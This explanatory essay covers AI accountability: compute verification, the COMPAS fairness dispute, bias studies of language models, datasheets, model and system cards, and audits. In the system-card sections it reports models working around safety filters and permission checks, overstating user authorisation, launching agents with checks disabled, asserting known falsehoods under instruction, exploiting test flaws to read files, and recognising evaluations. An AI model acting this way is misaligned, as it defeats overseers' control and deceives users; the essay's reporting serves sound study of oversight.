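Others want to prove facts about training. The thresholds in the AI Act and California's law depend on how much computing power a developer used, and regulators mostly have to trust the developer's own figure. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that developers could prove such facts without revealing their methods, and that any international agreement on frontier AI would need this kind of verification. Anthropic suggests that proofs of replies could also help verify compliance with rules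 on the pace of AI development.

A proof about training covers only the run the developer has declared. A company could prove that one run stayed below the EU's threshold while conducting a second, undeclared run in another building. To find the second run, inspectors would have to count chips, measure electricity use or visit data centres.

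## Fairness between groups

A bank could prove that it applied one formula to everyone and still wrongly refuse far more people in one group than in another. Most of the proposals therefore also asked for fairness between groups. The FAT/ML social impact statement told developers to calculate false positives and false negatives separately for each group, but did not say what to do if the results differed. The dispute over ProPublica's investigation soon showed that this question was hard to answer.

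### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, the Northpointe program that rated Paul Zilly a high risk, scores defendants from 1 to 10. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters tested it by obtaining scores from Broward County, Florida, and searching public records for new arrests over the following two years. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, so the reporters counted anything above 4 as higher risk.

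| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher score, which was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. COMPAS more often overrated the risk from Black defendants and underrated the risk from white ones, so ProPublica concluded that it was biased.

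Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion on the basis of positive predictive value, the share of people with a higher score who were arrested again. That share was nearly the same for both groups, so a higher score indicated a similar chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines both standards precisely. Error rate balance requires a score's false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups, and predictive parity requires the same of its positive predictive value. A defendant who will never reoffend cares about the false positive rate, because it is her chance of getting a higher score anyway, while a judge looking at a higher score cares about its predictive value.

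### Why a score cannot meet both standards

Chouldechova showed that the two standards conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends. Then, writing FPR and FNR for the two error rates and PPV for positive predictive value:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A share *p* of the group reoffends, and the score correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of the group wrongly flagged by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the formula for the false positive rate.

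Suppose a score has a predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people.

- Base rate of 50 per cent: 500 people reoffend and the score flags 400 of them. Four in five flags are correct, so it also flags 100 people who do not reoffend. That is 100 out of 500, a false positive rate of 20 per cent.
- Base rate of 20 per cent: 200 people reoffend and the score flags 160 of them, along with 40 people who do not reoffend. That is 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent.

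Someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both. In the Broward County data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because these rates differed, only a perfect predictor could have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria.

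A developer can choose which standard to give up. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept its predictive value equal across the two groups and also matched their false positive rates, it would have to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up equal predictive value, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. But then two people with the same score could get different treatment because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

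The choice of fairness measure should depend on what happens to people with higher scores. If a higher score adds a year to a sentence, the gap in ProPublica's figures means that, among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If a higher score leads to an offer of help, a false positive does much less harm. ProPublica therefore chose the better measure for sentencing, but Northpointe could not simply have fixed the gap.

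ProPublica also kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). This hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only from people with the same outcome, but it distorted predictive value, the measure Northpointe preferred.

Both sides also face a more basic problem, because their data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and all three measures could be misleading.

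### What the measures need

The COMPAS dispute was possible because there was a fixed outcome (a new arrest within two years), the sheriff's office had recorded each defendant's race, and the program made one kind of judgement that the reporters could mark right or wrong.

Comparing error rates between groups requires a known outcome, a record of each person's group and a clear decision, and open-ended text normally has none of these. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to negotiate her salary, and it suggests a lower figure than it would suggest to a man. No later event will show what the right figure was. She may not have mentioned her sex, although her wording may reveal it. The reply also contains a dozen pieces of advice rather than a single decision. A researcher could send the same question under male and female names and compare the figures, which would reveal a disparity but not an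 error rate.

If a bank uses the same model to approve or refuse loans, the fairness measures mostly work again, because the outcome is repayment, the decision is yes or no, and the bank can compare groups if it knows who belongs to them. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it had that problem with its old loan scorer too.

### Fairness guarantees for language models

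*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no one can guarantee that a large language model is fair in general. It reviews the technical definitions of fairness developed for narrower systems and finds that each either makes no sense for a general-purpose model or is impractical.

The simplest definition of fairness requires a model to ignore sensitive facts such as sex or national origin. A bank can remove these facts from a table by deleting a column, but they appear throughout ordinary text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story about Alice, who finds a trip to South America easy because she was raised in Portugal. If the mention of Portugal is removed, the reader no longer knows why the trip was easy or that Alice probably went to Brazil. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location and sex from posts that don't state them.

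Fairness definitions that compare groups need a specified population, but a general-purpose model has users almost everywhere. They also need a list of facts that should not matter, and that list changes with the task. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so removing information about sex from the model to suit the lender would make it worse for the doctor.

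Models that are each fair on their own can also be unfair in combination. Suppose an employer requires applicants to pass two models, each of which passes half the men and half the women. If both models pass the same men but entirely different women, half the men get through and none of the women do.

The word "impossibility" is a little strong for this argument. Chouldechova proved her result, but Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop theirs mathematically. They also acknowledge that new definitions might avoid the difficulties, and that they have not measured the extent to which a model could satisfy the existing ones. They have a good case against certifying a model as fair for every use. They still want developers to share information about real use, and researchers to test models in particular settings, perhaps using AI to cover more of them.

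Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, propose duties based on a similar view. Providers, the companies that make models available to others, would disclose whom they serve and study how development choices affect fairness later. Deployers would disclose information about their users and how they personalise the system, and test it in the settings where they use it. The researchers decline to prescribe results, such as a rule that one group's selection rate must be at least 80 per cent of another's.

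This division of work makes sense because a developer cannot foresee a particular bank's applicants, and the bank cannot study how the model was trained. But a company could report a large disparity, do nothing about it and still meet its duty. Raman and colleagues accept that information does not guarantee accountability, though they note that published audits have sometimes shamed companies into changing their products. For hiring or lending, where someone can define a fair result, legislators should probably require more than disclosure.

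### Hiring and dialect in current models

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matching applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran the same test on 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to answer yes or no when asked whether to offer a telephone interview.

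GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. This gap is larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other six showed a weaker gap in the same direction or no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

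Gao and colleagues think that changes in the training that shapes a model's behaviour reversed the bias. This is plausible, but their evidence for the older pattern comes from one model. A preference for Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment, so many of these models were still biased, but in the opposite direction. An auditor who looked only for bias against these groups would have missed it.

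*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found less bias in five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The study sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care, in which the models rated people individually, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing, though the rankings for lending and medical care were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty. Being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one.

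Removing names from job applications does not make them anonymous. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. They varied a short section on interests and community work to suggest one of five backgrounds. Open-weight models identified the background about 76 per cent of the time. They identified it every time when the clues were explicit, but only 9 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were faint.

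Chen and Xiao also found that the form of the question could create an apparent bias. When models had to choose between two résumés, minority applicants appeared to be selected only 39 per cent as often as Anglo ones, far below the 80 per cent that American auditors often use as a warning threshold. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94 per cent of pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared. They call the first result spurious, but an employer with one interview left to offer also has to choose, so the same effect could put a real applicant at a disadvantage.

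Dialect bias is easier to find, though its practical effect is less certain. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) gave ten open-weight models 260 statements, each in four versions with the same meaning: Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how likely each model was to use words such as "reliable" or "shady" to describe the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

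On average, the models linked both African American English and Pidgin to more negative words than Standard American English. When a Pidgin speaker was a tenant, negative words were about 20 per cent more likely, and "corrupt" was 68 per cent more likely. When the speaker was a neighbour, "foreign" was more than twice as likely. Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English with landlords, so signs that a speaker was Nigerian cannot alone explain the results.

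These effects were only modestly larger than those from a meaningless change, such as replacing a liking for red with a liking for blue. Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, which looks more like an erratic response to unfamiliar text than a consistent stereotype. Abdullah and Orji measured the probabilities of words rather than decisions about tenants, so their results are a good reason to test housing software for dialect bias but do not show how many people would lose a home.

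### Equal help with grave harm

A test of parity between groups can fail the safest version of a model. Suppose a developer tests whether a model will help people break into hospital computers, using 1,000 requests that appear to come from each of two groups. The first version gives working help 300 times to each group, and the second 900 times to each. Both pass because the gap between the groups is zero. A third version helps one group ten times and the other never, so it fails, although it is by far the safest of the three.

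Each of Chouldechova's standards is an equality between groups. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the rates at which the model helps the two groups do harm, parity requires *h*₁ = *h*₂. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ requests, the number of harmful answers is *n*₁*h*₁ + *n*₂*h*₂, which can grow without limit even when the rates are equal. "A Mulching Proposal", a 2019 satire, made a similar point by describing a system that selected elderly people fairly and turned them into slurry.

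This gap mattered less for the bank's loan model. A bank loses money if it makes too many bad loans or refuses too many good customers, so it already has a reason to limit its total errors, and the main question for outsiders is who suffers from them. The developer of a hacking model, by contrast, does not pay for the hospital's losses. The accountability proposals did not present parity as a complete test of safety, however. The FAT/ML principles, for instance, covered worst-case results separately, under accuracy.

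A defender of the fairness approach could reply that this test compares users, who are the attackers, when it should compare victims. An attack on a hospital does the most harm to patients with no other hospital nearby. Raman and colleagues want fairness research to cover effects on society as a whole, such as whether climate damage from AI falls hardest on communities with the fewest resources. Assessors who compared victims might well find the hacking model unfair.

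This reply is right about whom to study, and it gives governments a reason to protect the weakest hospitals first. But its objection is still to the inequality, not to the attack. If an attack injures 90 people in a poor district and 10 in a rich one of the same size, injuring another 80 in the rich district would remove the inequality. An attack that stopped every payment in a country might also affect most groups about equally. Someone has to limit the harm itself, as developers try to do with capability thresholds, and then ask separately who bears the remaining harm.

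### Results by group and valid tests

The Gender Shades audit, model cards and New York's bias audit law all rely on breaking results down by group, which is also useful for testing dangerous capabilities. Suppose 95 per cent of harmful test requests are in English and the model wrongly helps with 1 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent are in a less common language, and it helps with 20 per cent of those. The overall failure rate is just under 2 per cent, which hides the serious weakness in the less common language. Unlike loan applicants, who cannot choose their group, an attacker can choose which language to use, so the worst result matters more than the average.

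*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that how users signalled their identity affected how often two open-weight models refused requests and how much they softened sensitive content, so the models protected people unevenly.

A fixed fairness threshold can raise false alarms for small groups and miss real differences in large ones. Suppose an employer accepts half of all applicants regardless of group, and an auditor raises an alarm if any group's rate falls below 80 per cent of the overall rate. A group of 20 would set off the alarm by chance in about one audit in eight. A group of 2,000 with an acceptance rate of 45 per cent would not set it off, although chance would rarely produce a rate that far below 50 per cent. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and identify groups too small to support any conclusion.

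Fairness researchers also asked whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, which social scientists call validity. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which predicted medical costs as a substitute for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The software could therefore predict costs accurately and still choose the wrong people. In a paper first posted that year, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that many disputes about fairness come from such mismatches between what a system measures and what it is meant to measure.

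Tests of current models have the same problem. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. The models also ranked all four applicants equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties were not evidence about racial bias.

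The researchers then disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications. In a multiple-choice question, the models identified 70 per cent of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but they gave the same answer for 74 per cent of requests that contained no comparison between groups. When they could answer in their own words, they identified 2 per cent of the disguised tests. The multiple-choice options had evidently suggested the answer. Anyone who asks a model whether it knows that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities could also word the question in a way that suggests the answer.

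Vohra and Ravikiran also added disparities of known size to the data to check that their method could find bias. It measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10. An evaluator who finds no hacking ability in a model can make a similar check by running the test on another model known to have it.

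## Documentation

Results for separate groups help only if the people choosing a model can see them. In 2018 most datasets and trained models came with little such information, so researchers, largely at Microsoft and Google, proposed two standard documents, the datasheet for datasets and the model card for trained models. Frontier developers now publish system cards, which are much longer.

### Datasheets

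In electronics, even the cheapest component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, wanted the same for data. Their datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups:

- Motivation: why the creators made the dataset, and who paid for it.
- Composition: what it contains, what is missing, which groups of people appear in it, and whether anyone could identify them.
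- Collection: how and when the creators got the data, what they paid any crowdworkers, and whether the people in the data knew and consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- Uses: what people have done with the dataset, what else it might suit, and what nobody should use it for.
- Distribution: who can get it, and under what licence.
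- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and how users hear about updates.

Dataset creators should read all the datasheet questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. A datasheet for the ten years of résumés Amazon used to train its hiring tool, for example, would have recorded that most came from men, and the engineers might have seen the problem before they trained the tool.

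Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. After advice from lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges that some of its questions have no good answer for data scraped from the web. OpenAI could not have asked the writers of the eight million web pages used to train GPT-2 for consent, but it could have answered most of the questions about composition, such as which websites the text came from.

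### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany a released model. It has nine sections:

- Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, equipment and conditions that might affect performance.
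- Metrics: how the developers measured performance, and any cut-off the model uses to make decisions.
- Evaluation data: which data they tested it on, and why.
- Training data: the same details if possible, or at least how groups are distributed in the data.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations, such as older women.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, and steps taken to reduce them.
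- Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the tests.

The intended-use section of a model card lets a reader quickly see what the model is for. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. They had in mind mistakes by well-meaning users, such as running a model on text that is too short for it. Such a warning does not stop someone who wants to misuse the model.

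"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model's developers intended it for uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing photographs to blind people, mainly for younger audiences. They ruled out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs had marked visible smiles, not feelings. The model's reports of a smile were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed more smiles among men than among women. The test photographs had no labels for race or skin type, a gap the developers listed under caveats.

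The weak results for older men matter less in a product for young people. That is a reasonable use of the intended-use section. But a less honest developer could test a model first and then define its intended use to exclude the uses where it performed badly.

Mitchell and colleagues intended a model card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its risks. The card was therefore advice for potential users of a model that someone else had already decided to release.

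### From model cards to system cards

Model cards spread widely after Hugging Face adopted them for the models it hosts. OpenAI published short ones for GPT-2 and GPT-3. In March 2023, it published a system card of about 60 pages for GPT-4, which described tests by outside experts and OpenAI's steps to make the model safer. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to describe the training data, citing competition and safety. Less than three years earlier, the GPT-3 paper had listed the five collections of text used to train the model and the share of training that each supplied.

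A system card covers a model together with the software around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, so a test of the parameters alone would not show a Fable user which requests the safeguards will block.

The table sets Anthropic's card beside the 2019 template.

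| Section in the 2019 template | What Anthropic's September 2026 card has |
| --- | --- |
| Model details | Two configurations of one model, and the date its knowledge ends |
| Intended use | A reference to a policy on prohibited and high-risk uses |
| Factors | Mainly safeguards, languages and settings such as coding or web browsing |
| Metrics | Capability thresholds, responses to harmful requests, scores on standard tests |
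| Evaluation data | Public, partner and in-house tests |
| Training data | Less than a page on sources and filtering |
| Quantitative analyses | Long chapters on dangerous capabilities, misuse, alignment and general ability, and about seven pages on bias and integrity |
| Ethical considerations | Child safety, users' mental health and the model's own welfare |
| Caveats and recommendations | Passages on the limits of particular tests |

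The document has grown from one or two pages to more than 200. About 49 of those pages are the alignment assessment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic reports, for instance, that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a customer's instructions told it to assert something it recognized as false, it more often complied if it assessed the harm as low.

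Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched further agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, but a company that runs an agent ten million times could still see several hundred of them. A software company that rents a coding agent would want to know this. The 2019 template has no obvious place for it, because a smile detector only classifies images and cannot take actions of its own.

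Documentation of training data has shrunk most. Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but names no dataset and gives no proportions in that passage. It also writes that it works only with platforms that share its commitment to paying crowdworkers fairly, but it doesn't give pay rates there, which a datasheet would include. A later section called "Training data review" instead covers how the model behaved during training, including whether it lied or exploited flaws in the scoring.

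Results by group were the core of the 2019 template, and they make up most of the smile detector's card. They are a small part of the 2026 card, which contains far more about weapons and hacking than about bias. Its section on bias and integrity covers political even-handedness, a standard test of social bias, and election integrity. Comparing groups is harder for a general-purpose model than for a smile detector, but a bank that wants to score loan applicants still needs those results.

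The biggest change is in the document's purpose, as much of the 2026 card is evidence for Anthropic's decision to release the model and for the safeguards it chose. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It was somewhat unsure of the second judgement, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the previous version. Because the model was better at hacking, Anthropic also accepted that its filters would keep blocking some harmless requests. Outside testers contributed to the launch decision.

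Developers also handle out-of-scope uses differently now. The smile detector's developers could only advise people against using it to guess emotions, whereas Anthropic can block a forbidden request on its own servers. Users still get some guidance, such as how well the model resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people harmed by a model would use its card to seek a remedy, but very few of those people will read a 200-page card.

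### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023 a group of researchers has scored AI companies each year on what they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes all three editions. Each has 100 one-point indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. For example, a company can earn a point by disclosing its five largest sources of licensed training data. Companies earn points for disclosing their practices, even if the practices are bad.

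| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, heavily revised |
| Source of information | Researchers' search of public documents | Companies' own reports | Companies' reports for seven, researchers' search for six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The average rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, but these changes partly reflect the method. In 2024 companies could earn points by publishing new information in their reports, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and searched for the information themselves where a company had not sent a report. The 17-point fall is therefore a poor measure of how much more secretive companies became.

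Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure, though. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. New indicators are also unlikely to fully explain why Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, since Amazon's fell by only two.

In 2025 companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. In 2023 they had also disclosed little about training data, compute and effects on society. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their main models, but they averaged only 30 points.

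Companies have obvious reasons to keep quiet about their data. Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal risk, and in 2025 Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which should help, though a summary gives much less information than a datasheet.

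Secrecy about training data also makes the longer sections on capabilities less useful. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of problems it has never seen, and has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test because those problems were in its training data. It will score 68 per cent, and a reader cannot tell how much of that comes from memory. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

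### Ethics guidelines and ordinary model cards

Most models have no system card, only a short model card on a site such as Hugging Face. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew 43 requirements for model documentation from 26 ethics guidelines, three documentation templates and studies of existing cards. It then compared ten model cards with these requirements, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models popular in early 2025.

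The 2019 template covered 20 of the 43 requirements. The five praised cards together covered 13, and the five popular ones covered 11. All ten cards had information about data, training or test results. None covered explainability or how a person could override the model. Some mentioned possible bias but gave no details of how the developers had looked for it or reduced it.

Ten cards are a small sample, but half came from a list of good examples, so typical cards are probably worse. The missing entries on explainability are partly excusable, since nobody can yet reliably explain a large language model's outputs. But a developer could say so in one sentence, which would help a user who had promised explanations to customers.

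### Developers marking their own work

Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see model cards merely as marketing tools. Mitchell and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results.

Anthropic's September card illustrates what worries critics. In a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and because its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but the company set the threshold, reported the test and interpreted the result, and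 it would have had much less reason to look for flaws in the test if the model had scored low.

But the card also includes much that would not help market the model. Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Publishing system cards also gives critics specific claims to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, put the complaint "We Are Being Gaslit" in a heading about one of that card's autonomy risks.

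The criticism that these documents are publicity therefore applies more to the short cards than to the system cards. A system card's more serious weakness is that readers cannot see what the developer left out. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests, so readers usually have to trust the results unless outsiders have had access to the model.

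### Cards that go out of date

A card describes a model at one moment, but models and their safeguards change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, includes a list of corrections that shows this. Within two days the company changed how Fable 5 handled requests about building frontier language models, and it had to rewrite the passages on that safeguard. On 25 June it corrected the summary, which had given the alignment risk as "low" while the detailed chapter gave it as "very low".

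Documenting new versions is the easier part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release, and their second example shows how much versions can differ. An early version of a model for detecting toxic comments performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. Anthropic publishes a card for each version. The September model came twelve weeks after the June one, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next one ten weeks after that. That is a lot for readers to keep up with. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, concentrates on what is new in each, so it would help if developers published a short list of changes with every card.

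Documentation is harder to keep current when new evidence emerges about a model that people are already using. In June, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. By September, it had raised its assessment to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, but a customer who had read only the June card would not have known about the change.

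New tools are even harder to document, because the developer may never hear about them. Anthropic tested its September model's resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing. If a software company connects the model to its payments database, it has built a system that no card describes. Only the company can document that system, and it could record on one page which tools the agent has, what the agent may do without asking, and who is responsible for it.

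## Audit and outside access

Readers of a system card mostly have to trust the company that wrote it. An audit, in which someone other than the builders examines a system or its maker against stated criteria, should reduce the need for that trust. Most of the accountability proposals included some form of audit, but they differed widely on who the auditors should be.

An internal auditor works for the company but not on the team that built the system, and can read its code and question its engineers. The company decides whether anyone else sees the results. A contracted auditor is an outsider to whom the company gives access on agreed terms. An adversarial auditor has no agreement with the company. ProPublica's reporters were adversarial auditors when they tested COMPAS, so they could publish what they liked, but they never saw its formula.

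Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, distinguish internal from external auditors by whether they have a contract with the organization they audit, so hired outsiders count as internal. They note that auditors without a contract struggle to get information and are vulnerable to retaliation. They also collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that only some audits led to consequences such as a recall, a redesign or a new rule.

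### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known adversarial audit of the period, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), did have consequences. It tested three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted the results by sex and skin type. The services' error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. MIT News reported that two of the services were wrong more than 46 per cent of the time for women with the darkest skin, which is little better than chance.

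In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the same companies and added two that the first audit had not named. They published the results in 2019.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The two companies tested for the first time in 2018 performed about as badly as the other three had a year earlier. This suggests that publicity caused much of the other three's improvement, since general progress in the field should have helped all five. But a company that knows what is in a test can also train for it, so the gains on other photographs may have been smaller. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an old version of its software, and that guessing someone's sex is a different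 task from identifying them. In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition for a year.

Buolamwini and Gebru needed very little cooperation from the companies whose facial analysis services they tested in "Gender Shades" (2018). Anyone could buy access to the services, the correct answer for each photograph was known, and errors during the test harmed nobody. An outsider testing whether a model can break into a hospital's computers has none of these advantages.

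### The internal audit of 2020, stage by stage

Adversarial audits usually come too late to protect the first people a system harms. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, therefore proposed that companies audit their own systems during development. The nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google, described the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and considered this a strength.

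They called their framework SMACTR, after its five stages, and tried it on two imaginary clients of a software consultancy. One client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* describes what the auditors would do at each stage:

1. Scoping. The auditors study what the client wants and who could suffer from it, with hardly any contact with the software. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The company supplies the principles against which it wants the system judged.
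2. Mapping. They record who built what, interview the engineers and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace and other industries that lists each way a product could fail and what would follow. A false alarm from the abuse tool could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child dead. The photo booth could shut out autistic customers who smile differently.
3. Artifact collection. They check that all the paperwork exists, including datasheets and model cards, and can make the engineers write whatever is missing.
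4. Testing. They try to make the system fail, starting with the worst failures on the list, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles, agree repairs with the engineers, and file everything so that someone could later reconstruct the decisions.

The photo booth goes ahead after changes such as more varied training photographs and a screen asking customers for permission. The abuse tool might be delayed or cancelled. An audit that can end in cancellation goes further than a model card, which came after the decision to release.

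Much of this works for the coding agent. Auditors could list "finds a password and uses it" as a failure, plant a dummy password in a test system, count how often the agent takes it, and tighten its permissions. Raji and colleagues also wanted designers to anticipate foreseeable misuse. The scoping stage is harder to apply, because it starts from a client's request, and a general-purpose model has thousands of clients who have not yet decided what to ask for. A new model every ten or twelve weeks also leaves little time for a deliberately slow audit.

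Raji and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of internal audits, that the auditors share an interest with the people they examine. They hoped the documents from an internal audit would later help outside auditors, and thought internal audits should be only one part of a larger system of checks.

### Four proposals for checking a developer's claims

Three months later, a much larger group led by Miles Brundage of OpenAI published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), on how developers could make claims that people outside the company can verify. A developer may say that its model is safe or fair, but customers and governments often have no way to check. The paper covers AI development in general rather than decisions about individuals, and four of its ideas concern audits or something close to them.

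Third-party auditing was the least developed of the proposals. The report called for a task force to work out how to carry out such audits and who should pay for them, and the question of payment is still open. By 2026 several organisations were examining frontier models by agreement with the developers, and companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an institute to campaign for independent audits.

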